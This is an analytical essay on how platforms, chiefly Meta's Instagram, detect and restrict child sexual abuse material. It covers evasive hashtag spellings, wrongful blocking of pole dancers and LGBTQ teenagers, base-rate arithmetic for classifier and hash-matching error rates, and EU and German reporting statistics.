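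Meta set up a child-safety task force in June 2023 and promised to fix such recommendations. Five months later, tests by the Journal and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that its systems were still promoting such content, according to GigaLaw's *Despite Task Force, Meta Still Working To Limit Underage-Sex Content* (2023).

### What people do when a tag disappears

The most detailed evidence on how users respond comes from an older case. Around April 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that encouraged eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues studied what happened next in *#thyghgapp* (2016). Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues used the same data in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) to examine how the spelling of the tags had changed.

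The researchers collected 6.5 million public posts in late 2014, some of them almost four years old. They identified 17 hashtags that Instagram had restricted and 672 altered spellings of them, or about 40 for each. About 2.4 million posts used at least one of these 689 tags, and just over half of these used an altered spelling but none of the originals.

Stewart and colleagues measured how far a spelling had moved from the original by counting the letters someone would have to add, delete or replace. "Anarexia" is one letter away from "anorexia". Spellings three or four letters away became more common over time, and newcomers were especially likely to use them.

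The use of altered spellings might have been a fashion unrelated to the restrictions, so the researchers compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. Altered spellings appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but only 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets. Their share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram after the restrictions and did not change significantly on Twitter.

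The first comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Researchers couldn't search Instagram for many of the blocked tags, so they were more likely to miss posts that used only the original spelling. Some of the "altered" spellings were also ordinary words, including "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", two of the three most common one-step variants. More distant spellings are better evidence of evasion. Only 23 of the 4,043 tweets used a spelling more than one step from the original, while over 10% of the Instagram posts used one that was four steps away. The rise over time is also fairly convincing, since the researchers collected the older and newer posts in the same way.

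People clearly moved to new spellings, but it is unclear whether the restrictions made anyone's illness worse. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts with altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than the wider community did. But the people with the most severe illness may have been the most determined to keep posting. The data also include only people who posted, so they can't show how many gave up looking after a blocked search or never found the community.

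Newcomers' preference for unusual spellings is similarly hard to interpret. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some "newcomers" may have been members who opened new accounts after Instagram banned them. If so, these spellings are weak evidence of whether a block keeps out people searching for the first time.

Stevie Chancellor proposed leaving the hashtags searchable, adding links to organisations that can help, and suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. That seems right for eating disorders, because many of the people searching need help. But a platform can't simply apply the same design to the sale of child abuse images, as Instagram's warning screen showed.

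### Pole dancers and queer teenagers

In July 2019, Instagram hid almost all the popular hashtags for pole dancing. According to InPlay Magazine's *Pole Dance Organizations Petition Instagram*, the hidden tags included #poledancing, #polefitness and technical tags such as #pddeadlift, which dancers used to look up how others performed a move. Over 18,000 people signed a petition, *Instagram, please stop censoring pole dance*, complaining that Instagram had given hardly any explanation.

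Carolina Are, a researcher who pole dances herself, argues in *The Shadowban Cycle* (2021) that Instagram was trying to suppress sex work after a change in US law, and that its software may not have been able to distinguish pole dancing from stripping. Pole dancing grew out of stripping and still looks like it, and dancers need bare skin to grip the pole.

The paper studies her own experience, so it can't establish what the software was doing. But the restriction itself is not in doubt. Instagram's press team first denied to Are that it was demoting pole dancers, as she recalls in Pulpzine's *Dr Carolina Are is challenging the digital censorship of sex positive communities*, but Instagram apologised in the summer of 2019 and restored many of the hashtags. A few months later, the petition's organisers wrote in *Instagram censorship UPDATE and NEWS* that the problem had continued.

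Instagram described the demotion as an error. *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) cites other researchers who suspect that such errors may come from systems working as their conservative designers intended. "Error" seems a fair description for a fitness class, which broke no rule, but it fits a stripper's advertisement less well, because Meta's solicitation rule bans such advertisements even when the show is legal.

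In January 2025, User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* revealed that Instagram had been hiding results for #gay, #lesbian, #trans, #nonbinary and dozens of similar hashtags from anyone who had its sensitive content filter on. The filter is on by default for teenagers. A teenager who searched for one of these hashtags got a blank page and a prompt to read about Instagram's restrictions on "sexually explicit" content.

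Meta lifted the restriction after the journalist Taylor Lorenz asked about it. A spokesperson said the terms "were mistakenly restricted" and that Meta did not consider LGBTQ terms sensitive. Meta told Lorenz it was investigating when the mistake began but gave no timeline for the investigation, according to The Advocate's *Meta blocked teens from seeing LGBTQ+ content on Instagram*.

Lorenz writes that some teenagers and creators had tried to warn people about the filter, but their posts got little attention. Several teenagers told her they hadn't known about it, though they had struggled to find other young LGBTQ people on Instagram. Most adults would have seen normal results for the same search, so they were unlikely to notice the problem.

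Instagram's protections for teenagers have also missed content they should catch. For Tech Transparency Project's *Instagram Points Teen Users to Brutal Fight Videos*, researchers created an account for a fictional 15-year-old boy in June 2025 and searched for "fight". Instagram hid many of the results as sensitive but still offered the hashtag #fight, which led without restriction to videos of street fights and dogs tearing at each other. The test used one account on one day, but the hashtag was widely used, with 20.1 million posts.

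Instagram can hide even a hashtag with no sexual or violent meaning. The Markup's reporters posted 19 uncontroversial photographs and videos under an invented hashtag, #safemarkup, and reported 11 of them as spam. Almost two weeks later, Instagram hid the hashtag for several hours, with a message that it had hidden posts for breaking its rules. The delay makes it hard to tell whether the spam reports caused this. If they did, a small group of hostile users could get the hashtag of a community they disliked hidden in the same way.

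### Lawful users change their spelling too

Once a platform hides an ordinary word, people who have done nothing wrong start avoiding it. On TikTok, both people recovering from eating disorders and people promoting them use altered hashtags. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found one misspelled recovery tag 138 times, 69 of them with #recovery, and another 61 times, 55 of them with #recovery.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos with these substitute tags. Most of the summaries were about recovery, awareness or support. People write their own descriptions, and some may mention recovery only to avoid moderation, so this doesn't prove that the videos were helpful. But it does suggest that an odd spelling isn't a reliable sign of bad intent. One of the tags is the name of a famous singer, so blocking it would also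 hide posts by the singer's fans.

Chancellor's team removed posts with recovery hashtags from its data, so its figures don't measure how many people who were trying to get well also changed the spelling of their hashtags.

Substitute spellings make posts harder to find through search, even when they get past moderation. Dooz, a Palestinian local news outlet, avoids words such as "Palestine" and "occupation" on Instagram, puts dots inside others, and calls Gaza "the region". Its editor, Jalaa Abuarab, told The Markup that regular readers understand this but that people who search for news about the war won't find Dooz's reports. Similarly, if a sex educator respelled the name of an infection, existing followers would learn the new spelling, but a teenager searching for the usual one wouldn't find the posts.

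### What one word can prove

Whether a hashtag is good evidence of exploitation depends on who else uses it. Suppose sellers of abuse material invent a tag, and 950 of its 1,000 posts are advertisements. Blocking it would hide only 50 other posts. Now suppose the sellers move to an ordinary word with 500,000 posts a month, 100 of which are theirs. Blocking that word would hide 499,900 posts a month by other people, and only 0.02% of the hidden posts would be advertisements.

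A successful block can therefore make the next decision harder, because it gives sellers a reason to choose words that many other people use. The platform then needs evidence beyond the word itself. In the second example, it might look only at tagged posts from accounts that also display a price list and payment details. If this narrowed the 500,000 posts to 150, including 90 of the 100 advertisements, precision would be 60% and recall 90%. That isn't good enough for automatic bans, but reviewers could easily check 150 posts.

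Meta says it looks at more than 60 signals to identify potentially suspicious adults, such as whether teenagers block them and whether they repeatedly search for certain terms. It then prevents these adults from following one another on Instagram and stops recommending them to each other. These measures restrict particular accounts rather than hashtags, so they don't affect most people who use a given hashtag. They can still hurt someone whom Meta wrongly identifies as suspicious.

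Hashtag blocks remain worthwhile for terms that hardly anyone uses innocently. They hinder curious people who haven't yet found a seller, even if they do little to stop buyers who already follow several. For ambiguous words, platforms can take the milder step of removing the tag from suggestions, since people who know the word can still search for it. This can still harm isolated teenagers, who may depend on a suggestion to learn that a community exists.

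Hiding lawful sexual hashtags may also remove people who would otherwise report abuse. On Twitter, which allowed adult content, the Stanford researchers saw buyers and sellers of legal pornography urging others to report accounts that used their hashtags to offer CSAM. They found nothing similar on Instagram, and suggest that its ban on sex work may lead adult sellers there to avoid drawing attention to themselves. They caution that the two platforms differ too much for this comparison to support a general recommendation.

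## How often are the systems wrong?

Blocking a common hashtag can hide thousands of lawful posts for every advertisement it hides, because so few posts with that hashtag are advertisements. Similarly, software that scores images or messages can raise more false alarms than correct ones even with a tiny error rate, because exploitative uploads are so rare.

### Why rarity matters

Suppose users upload 100 million images to a platform, and 1,000 of them are exploitative. If the system finds 900 of these, its recall is 90%. Its precision depends on the false positive rate, the share of harmless uploads that it flags.

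| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative images flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless images flagged | 99,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 90% |

Suppose a system correctly flags 900 harmful images and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it handles 99.9% of harmless images correctly. But if it scans nearly 100 million harmless images, it will wrongly flag about 100,000 of them, so more than 99% of the images it flags will be harmless.

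The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate, the share of uploads that are exploitative, is 0.001% here. Most flags will be wrong unless the false positive rate is well below that.

Human review helps, but perhaps less than expected. Suppose reviewers look at everything the system flags at the 0.1% rate and judge 99% of the images correctly. They will confirm 891 exploitative images but also about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the confirmed images will still be harmless. Real reviewers may do better on holiday snaps and worse on young-looking adults, whom the software is also likely to misjudge.

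Actual base rates can be even lower. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) reports that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. The share was the same in 2023. These figures count only the CSAM that Microsoft found, so the true base rate is somewhat higher. For 90% of the items flagged in 2024 to be CSAM, Microsoft's tools could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 3.3 million. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one image of abuse.

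Even the Commission confuses precision with the false positive rate. It reports that Thorn can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". With 90% recall, both figures can be true only if about a tenth of the images are abusive. That proportion is possible on a suspect's hard drive or in a test set, but not among ordinary uploads to a social platform. At the base rate in the example above, a 0.1% false positive rate would give a precision below 1%.

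### One in 50 billion

The Commission says that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion, and calls this an estimate "on the basis of testing". Its only source is Hany Farid's testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in October 2019, which gave the figure without explaining it. In its conclusions, the Commission states the figure as fact.

The Commission doesn't specify the unit for the 50 billion figure, and the expected number of false matches depends heavily on it. If it means one error per 50 billion images, a company with Microsoft's volume would get a false match about once every five years.

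But the figure could also mean one error per 50 billion comparisons. Software compares each upload with every code on a list. With NCMEC's list of about 12 million codes, about one upload in 4,000 would match something by accident. For 9.6 billion uploads, that makes 2.3 million false matches a year, almost 90 times the number of items that Microsoft identified as CSAM. Microsoft would be unlikely to run such a system. If the figure refers to comparisons, either the software performs much better than the figure suggests or companies use much shorter lists or stricter thresholds.

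To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in 50 billion, a tester needs roughly 150 billion trials without an error. If each trial is a single image, Microsoft would need more than 15 years of uploads. If each trial is a pair of images, about 550,000 photographs would be enough, since they form 150 billion different pairs, although these overlap and so are weaker evidence than separate trials. The first test is close to impossible and the second is feasible, so if there was a test at all, the figure is more likely to be an error rate per comparison, which is the less reassuring meaning.

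The figure is so far an unverified claim by one of the software's creators, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test while the full algorithm is secret. The closest thing to an independent check is Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's experiment with photographs of faces. They found accidental matches, but their results don't give a rate for ordinary uploads, which are much more varied than a collection of faces.

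Even if the claim were correct, it would cover only accidental matches between different pictures, not innocent pictures listed by mistake. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024. At one accidental match per 50 billion images, Google would have had to check 500 billion images to get ten. The Commission doesn't report how many images Google checked or which hash it used, but mistakes on the list, or reviewers disagreeing with whoever listed the image, are more likely explanations.

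### What companies count as an error

EU law required the five companies to report how often their detection tools were wrong. Each chose its own method, so the error rates in the Commission's report are calculated from different quantities and can't be compared directly.

| Company | Error figure for 2024 | Number of errors | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 items that reviewers did not confirm as CSAM | 1,834 items that hash matching flagged |
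| Meta | 0.12% | About 1,800 items that Meta restored after appeals | About 1.5 million items that Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases in which moderators took no action | Cases that software flagged as grooming |
| LinkedIn | 0% | No reversed account actions | No appeals |
| Microsoft | None | – | – |

LinkedIn's 0% rate is zero divided by zero. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, but that it had reversed its initial decisions on 34 items.

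Google and Yubo both report the share of flags that people rejected, which is 100% minus precision. Yubo's figure is much higher, which makes sense because interpreting a conversation is far harder than recognising a known file. Both figures fell after 2023, Google's from 1.14% and Yubo's from 20%. Google's errors fell from 18 to 10, and with such small numbers, chance could account for much of the drop.

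A rejected flag isn't always a mistake, because Yubo's moderators may have taken no action on some conversations where the adult did have bad intentions but the evidence was weak. But rejected flags also have a downside, since a moderator may have read each conversation. If all 3,742 cases of solicitation that Yubo identified in 2024 began with an automatic flag, software also flagged about 560 other conversations that moderators took no action on.

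Meta calculated its 0.12% differently, counting a removal as an error only if the user appealed and Meta then reversed it. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million actions, or 5%. The calculation treats the other 95% as correct, and most of them may well have been. But some users will not have noticed the removal or known how to appeal, and others may not have wanted to argue with a company about an accusation of child abuse.

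Appeals can also produce wrong decisions. Meta rejected the appeals of the US couple whose posts about chest surgery it had removed as sexual solicitation. Both removals would have counted as correct in an error rate based on appeals until the Oversight Board took up the cases.

The appeals data give a rough range for Meta's errors. Meta restored 2.3% of the items that users appealed. If it had wrongly removed the same share of the items that nobody appealed, the total number of errors would be about 35,000 instead of 1,800. That estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but it also relies on Meta having decided every appeal correctly. The published figure of 0.12% is best read as a minimum.

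This ratio can also fall when nothing has improved. It was 0.32% in 2023, when users appealed 7% of actions and Meta restored 4.6% of the items they appealed. In 2024, Meta may have made fewer mistakes or become stricter about appeals, or users may have given up on appealing. The Commission declined to draw conclusions from the appeal figures because the companies had explained so little about why they reinstated content.

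Yubo's error rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. In 2023, Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU for child sexual abuse offences and restored about 50 after appeals. By Meta's method, its error rate would be 0.65% instead of 20%. In 2024, it received 31 complaints and reinstated nobody, so its error rate would be zero instead of 13%. Both methods can be accurate, since moderators dismiss many bad flags before anyone loses an account. The difference between Yubo's 13% and Meta's 0.12% therefore doesn't show that Meta's software is a hundred times better. The Commission encourages that conclusion by stating that its table covers only the accuracy of the technologies, without human review, which can't be true of a figure based on appeals.

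Reviewers also miss some errors. Google restored 19 accounts after appeals in 2024, although its reviewers had rejected only 10 flagged items. The Commission does not say why Google restored the accounts, so some may have been restored for reasons other than faulty detection.

### Half of the reports to the German police

European debates about scanning private messages often cite a much larger figure, 48%. This is the share of reports sent by NCMEC to Germany's federal police, the BKA, in 2024 that were not relevant under German criminal law. The BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC that year, of which 106,353 were relevant, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a joint press release by the Bundesministerium des Innern (the interior ministry) and the BKA.

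In 2023, just over half of the reports were irrelevant. The BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen* lists 180,287 reports for that year, of which 89,336 were relevant, according to a parliamentary question reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025). Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that about half were still irrelevant in June 2026.

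Critics of scanning treat this as the software's error rate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer cites the German police and a former EU commissioner for an "actual error rate" of 50–75%, far above what the companies admit. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, told Meister that almost half of the reports were false ("Falschmeldungen").

But the BKA checks whether a report describes a crime under German law, not whether the software worked. If it does, staff work out which local police force is responsible and pass the report on. The companies and NCMEC apply different standards. The Bundesregierung explains that US law obliges NCMEC to forward its information to foreign police. NCMEC's own "exploitative" category includes pictures that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Software can therefore find what its designers wanted and still produce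 a report that the BKA sets aside. Sweden gave the Commission the same explanation for having fewer investigations than reports, and added that several reports may concern one user.

The BKA also counts reports, not images or automatic flags. A report may contain several files, and it may have started with a complaint from another user rather than with software. People at the company may have reviewed it before it reaches Germany, and the BKA says NCMEC also checks companies' reports. The German figures exclude the false flags that these checks removed and the millions of harmless images that the software correctly ignored.

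If the BKA correctly judged the reports it received in 2024, at most 48% of them were about innocent material that software had misread. It is unclear whether the true share is close to 48% or far below it, because nobody has published the BKA's reasons for setting reports aside.

A "relevant" report does not always identify an offender. The German government mentions people whose phones automatically downloaded an illegal image from a group chat, and parents who found such an image on their child's phone and forwarded it to warn other parents. Since 2024, prosecutors have been able to drop these cases. In both, the software would have classified the image correctly, but it would be a mistake to infer that the user was a danger to children.

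For a later stage of the process, BKA president Holger Münch said that the BKA had passed 16,000 cases to state authorities from roughly 205,000 reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can combine several reports, so it would be misleading to conclude from these figures that 92% of reports were worthless.

Vogtschmidt's objection still matters because she was also complaining about the intrusion. In 2024, the German police received about 270 reports a day that described no crime under German law, and some of them may have contained teenagers' private pictures. It would hardly matter to those teenagers whether the software had made a mistake or worked as intended.

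### Meta's precision for everything it removes

Meta publishes a much broader measure, covering all kinds of removals, from spam to nudity. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. At the end of the first half of 2026, Meta reported averages of around 91% and 92%.

Meta also announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. These are the same mistakes as the one wrong removal in ten, measured as a share of all posts instead of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of all posts, and about a tenth of those removals were wrong. The 0.1% figure depends heavily on how many acceptable posts people make. If the total number of posts doubled and Meta removed none of the extra ones, the percentage would halve but the number of mistakes would stay the same.

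A small percentage of hundreds of billions of posts is still a large number. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Meta's own summary gives only the percentages, so the counts rely on Nightingale's article. They are plausible because, at 90% precision, 36.5 million mistakes would mean about 365 million removals on Facebook, where Meta acts against hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter. Together, the two counts would mean more than 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

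Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the posts it has removed and calculating the share they label as rule-breaking. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The page's example reverses the meaning of precision, describing 98% precision as 9,800 out of 10,000 posts "incorrectly identified as violating". The measure covers most, but not yet all, of Meta's enforcement actions.

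Like any precision figure, this one measures errors against Meta's own rules, however broad they are. The false-positive count also covers only removals, so it excludes lawful posts that Instagram kept up but hid from hashtag pages.

Changes in labellers' training can also shift what counts as breaking a rule. Late in 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to posts with prohibited nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. If such changes can raise the measured share by about half, they can presumably also change how many nudity removals Meta counts as correct.

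It is hard to tell whether Meta's precision has improved over a longer period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, implying a precision of 80–90%. That estimate excluded actions against large-scale spam attacks. If the newer figures include them, some of the apparent improvement may come from counting spam, which is often easy to recognise.

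### What an average can hide

Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that overall precision mostly reflects the areas with the most removals. On Facebook, it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Precision could therefore be 91% across the whole platform and almost anything in a small category such as sexual solicitation.

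Meta estimates precision separately for different types of violation before adding up its mistakes. But when it has too few samples of one type for a reliable estimate, it uses the precision of the next broader grouping. A small category in which Meta makes many mistakes can therefore be given the higher precision of the broader grouping.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of users. For example, a hypothetical platform removes a million posts in a month, including 20,000 from sex educators. In practice, LGBTQ people, sex workers and sex educators report wrongful removals more often than other users.

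| | Sex educators | Everyone else | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 11,000 | 78,400 | 89,400 |
| Precision | 45% | 92% | 91% |
| Posts that follow the rules | 500,000 | 500,000,000 | 500,500,000 |
| Share of these wrongly removed | 2.2% | 0.016% | 0.018% |

The platform could accurately report a precision of 91% and wrongful removals of far less than 0.1% of posts, even though most of its removals of sex educators' posts are mistakes. Educators' permitted posts are 140 times as likely to be removed as other people's. An educator who publishes one permitted post a day can expect to lose one about every six weeks, compared with one every 17 years for anyone else who posts daily.

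A routine quality check would probably miss this. A random sample of 5,000 removals would include only about 100 posts by sex educators, enough to estimate the precision of those removals to within about 10 percentage points. The platform would also have to know which users are sex educators. For some other groups, it would need to record who is gay or who sells sex, and many people would understandably not want a platform to keep that list.

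Overall precision also gives the company little reason to fix the problem, and a team with that target will start with users other than sex educators. Halving wrongful removals among sex educators would raise precision for the whole platform from 91.1% to 91.6%, while halving them among everyone else would raise it to about 95%.

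## What has automated detection achieved, and what does it still miss?

Anyone who wants fewer wrongful removals also has to consider the child sexual abuse that the same software finds. This abuse usually happens in private, and the victim may be too young to talk or may depend on the abuser. But if the abuser shares a picture, software can bring it to police attention even when nobody reports it.

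### Twenty-one million reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. According to NCMEC, members of the public sent about 170,000 of the reports and companies sent the rest. Some of the companies' reports began with a user's complaint, but at Meta these seem to be a small minority. In the last three months of 2025, Meta removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content from Facebook and Instagram, and it found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only what Meta removed, so it would be the same if Meta had missed another 13 million pieces that nobody reported.

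NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 of the year's reports to the police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. That is about one report in 400, or roughly 145 a day. In more than 800 reports, an offender had travelled to meet a child.

Detection also helps people whose abuse ended long ago. One child's images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC, an average of almost 200 times a day. No survivor could search for that many copies, and trying would mean looking at the abuse again. Hash matching can block a copy at upload, before other users see it. When NCMEC had to notify a platform about an image or video already online, removal took an average of 2.6 days.

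The harm to survivors goes beyond the original pictures. NCMEC also asks platforms to remove sexual comments about identified victims and posts that reveal their personal details, so some survivors evidently have to worry about strangers knowing who they are. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* adds that offenders use AI to turn old abuse images into new ones, which no existing hash list will contain.

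Victims sent the CyberTipline over 5,700 reports themselves in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, in addition to the requests young people made through Take It Down. Some of this growth may come from greater awareness of the services. Even so, thousands of victims wanted someone to act on the material, which is a strong argument against treating detection only as an intrusion.

### What the increases mean

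Reports of online enticement, the category that includes grooming and sexual extortion, rose by 158% in 2025 to 1.4 million. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. Both increases followed the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that requires companies to report these offences as well as CSAM, which they already had to report.

A new reporting duty can raise the number of trafficking reports even if the amount of trafficking stays the same. If companies went from reporting a quarter of the trafficking they knew about to reporting all of it, reports would rise by 300%. NCMEC describes the new figures as a more realistic reflection of how many children traffickers sell online. The increase is better evidence of past underreporting than of growth in trafficking.

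The figures for AI need even more care. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them after finding suspected CSAM in data for training AI models, and these reports contained no information that could lead to an offender or a victim. NCMEC's counts of reports about users' conduct are serious but far smaller: just over 7,000 for generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, another 30,000 for uploading a file and typing instructions to try to generate it, and 145,000 for feeding existing abuse files into AI tools without written instructions.

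Companies also seem poor at recognising AI-made images, or at least at labelling them. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies marked only about 11,000. This matters because investigators need to know whether a picture shows a real child in danger.

A fall in reports can be just as misleading. According to the European Commission, reports concerning the EU fell by almost 30% in 2024. Reports from chat, messaging and email services fell by 59%, from about 832,000 to 344,000, while reports from social media and gaming platforms rose by 12%. NCMEC attributes part of a similar worldwide fall to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. If that is right, much of the material may still be circulating unseen by the companies.

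### Children identified and offenders convicted

The strongest evidence for detection would be a count of children police found because of it. The temporary EU law allowed companies to scan private messages voluntarily and required member states to report how many children they had identified and how many offenders courts had convicted. The national figures for 2024 add up to 22,473 children, but the countries counted very different things.

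| Country | Reports received in 2024 | Children identified in 2024 | What the count of children covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 | 19,344 | All investigations, possibly including abuse with no link to the internet |
| Finland | 13,954 | 1,045 | Cases that staff had labelled as online abuse, probably an undercount |
| Sweden | 23,834 | 118 | Only cases that led to a police report |
| Austria | 18,276 | 6 | Only children identified through NCMEC reports |

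Germany accounts for 86% of the total, so the EU figure is mostly a German police statistic about child sexual abuse in general. Malta's count jumped from 6 in 2022 to 889 in 2023, then fell to 18, because the 2023 figure came from a social welfare agency instead of the police.

Austria's figure gives the most direct answer, at about one child identified for every 3,000 reports. Many of the other reports may concern old images of children from other countries, whom Austrian police had little chance of identifying. Romania told the Commission that it had identified no Romanian victims, explaining that most of the material was already known internationally. A report about an old image can still lead police to the person who shared it.

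The conviction figures have the same problem. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures were limited to cases that began with NCMEC reports. Estonia had four such convictions in 2024. Sweden had 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, but it counts only final judgments, so many recent cases may still be in the courts.

Sweden's statistics also show a delay in police handling of reports, which better software wouldn't fix. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that they had not prioritised, some dating back to 2018. A report may therefore have waited five years even if a company detected the abuse correctly and reported it at once.

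The Commission had to assess whether scanning was proportionate, that is, whether its benefits for children justified the intrusion into everyone else's messages. It concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer. It also refused to set a minimum number of rescued children that would justify scanning, given how badly abuse damages a child's life. That refusal is reasonable, but assessing proportionality still requires knowing roughly how many children scanning helps.

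The Commission nevertheless found "no indications" that the law was disproportionate, and wrote that voluntary reporting appeared to contribute significantly to protecting many children. The claim about protecting children is plausible, but the lack of indications is weak support for the law, because data too incomplete to show that scanning is proportionate could easily fail to show that it isn't. To settle the matter, governments would have to follow a sample of reports from the first flag to the final outcome, recording the children whom the police would not otherwise have found and the innocent people whom they investigated.

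### Advertisements that passed review

Automated review can miss child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even in paid advertisements, which ought to be among the easiest places to catch it. Meta checks ads automatically before they run and can investigate the advertiser, but it admits that its review may not catch every violation. In September 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reported more than 300 ads with suspected CSAM that had run on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most used AI to turn a photograph of a child into a sexual video. The researchers traced several of the photographs to real children.

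The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports 332 such advertisements, which reached more than 29,000 people. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had already removed many of them, that most had appeared fewer than 200 times, and that the advertisers had spent less than $5,000 in total. He added that the people behind them often change tactics to get past Meta's systems.

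Meta's reply addresses how many people saw the videos, but not why the review approved them. A small audience also makes little difference to a girl whose photograph an advertiser has turned into pornography. However, nobody outside Meta knows how many similar advertisements the review blocked, so the 332 can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

*Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026), a letter to Meta from San Francisco's city attorney, cites cases in which Meta removed one advertisement but decided that an identical one broke no rule. Hash matching should have caught such repeats, even if the videos were new when they first appeared. The researchers had reported 129 active advertisements to Meta, which took at least a week to review them and answered that 73 did not violate its standards. Chiu's office looked at many of the advertisements and agreed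 that they appeared to contain CSAM.

This second failure is more worrying than the first because platforms rely on user reports to catch what software misses, and these reports came from specialists who knew what they were looking at. Meta was able to act quickly, removing about 150 advertisements within hours after the researchers shared their full findings. Tech Transparency Project still found dozens more in the following days.

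Meta had also removed 113 of the advertisements under rules about adult content or general violations, without mentioning children. It relabelled them as child exploitation only after the researchers pointed this out. Removing an advertisement under the wrong rule takes the video down, but it leaves child exploitation out of the company's statistics and may mean that nobody reports the advertiser to the CyberTipline. Chiu asked Meta to explain how it ensures that such advertisements reach NCMEC.

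### Flags that nobody acts on

Some failures happen after automated detection has worked. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other social media companies, quotes internal documents and testimony about such failures. The brief selects quotations to support the plaintiffs' case, but several are quite specific.

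According to the brief, Meta had classifiers for CSAM and for content that sexualises children, but did not automatically delete what they flagged, even at a score of 100%. In 2021, product managers rejected automatic deletion, citing a "high risk" of false positives, harsh penalties for users, and too few staff to handle appeals.

The plaintiffs go too far in describing this as leaving "known child pornography" online, because a high classifier score is not a confirmed finding, and an innocent person could lose their account over a mistake. But their argument that Meta could have hired more people to handle appeals is hard to rebut. With enough staff to correct mistakes quickly, Meta could have deleted more abuse material without leaving as many wrongly accused users locked out.

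Without automatic deletion, much depended on human reviewers, and there were also too few of them. In November 2020, during the pandemic, Meta had about 30% of the capacity it needed to review child exploitation imagery. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of every 100 abusive images, but reviewers have time for only 30% of the flags. If they choose at random, they will reach 27 of the 100, so the platform's recall is 27% even though the classifier's is 90%.

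Meta's block lists failed in a similar way. In January 2024, a team discovered that Instagram's search was not applying several terms that Meta had already listed as dangerous to children, so people could still search for them.

The best-known testimony in the brief comes from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023. She described a "17x" limit for accounts involved in the "trafficking of humans for sex", under which an account could incur "16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation" before Meta suspended it for the seventeenth. She called this a very high threshold by industry standards.

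The two descriptions cover different conduct. Allowing sixteen chances would be indefensible for someone selling a trafficked child, but much less shocking for a stripper who keeps posting the dates of a legal show. The testimony does not show how many of the violations involved coercion or children. If Meta applied the same limit to all of them, it treated traffickers and sex workers as a single problem, when no single limit could have been right for both.

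*Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an After Babel essay that argues for keeping children off Meta's platforms, counts victims in US federal sex trafficking cases from 2019 to 2023. Of the 949 victims whose place of recruitment was known, traffickers recruited 215 (23%) on Facebook or Instagram. The share among all victims could be lower, since online recruitment leaves messages that prosecutors can find.

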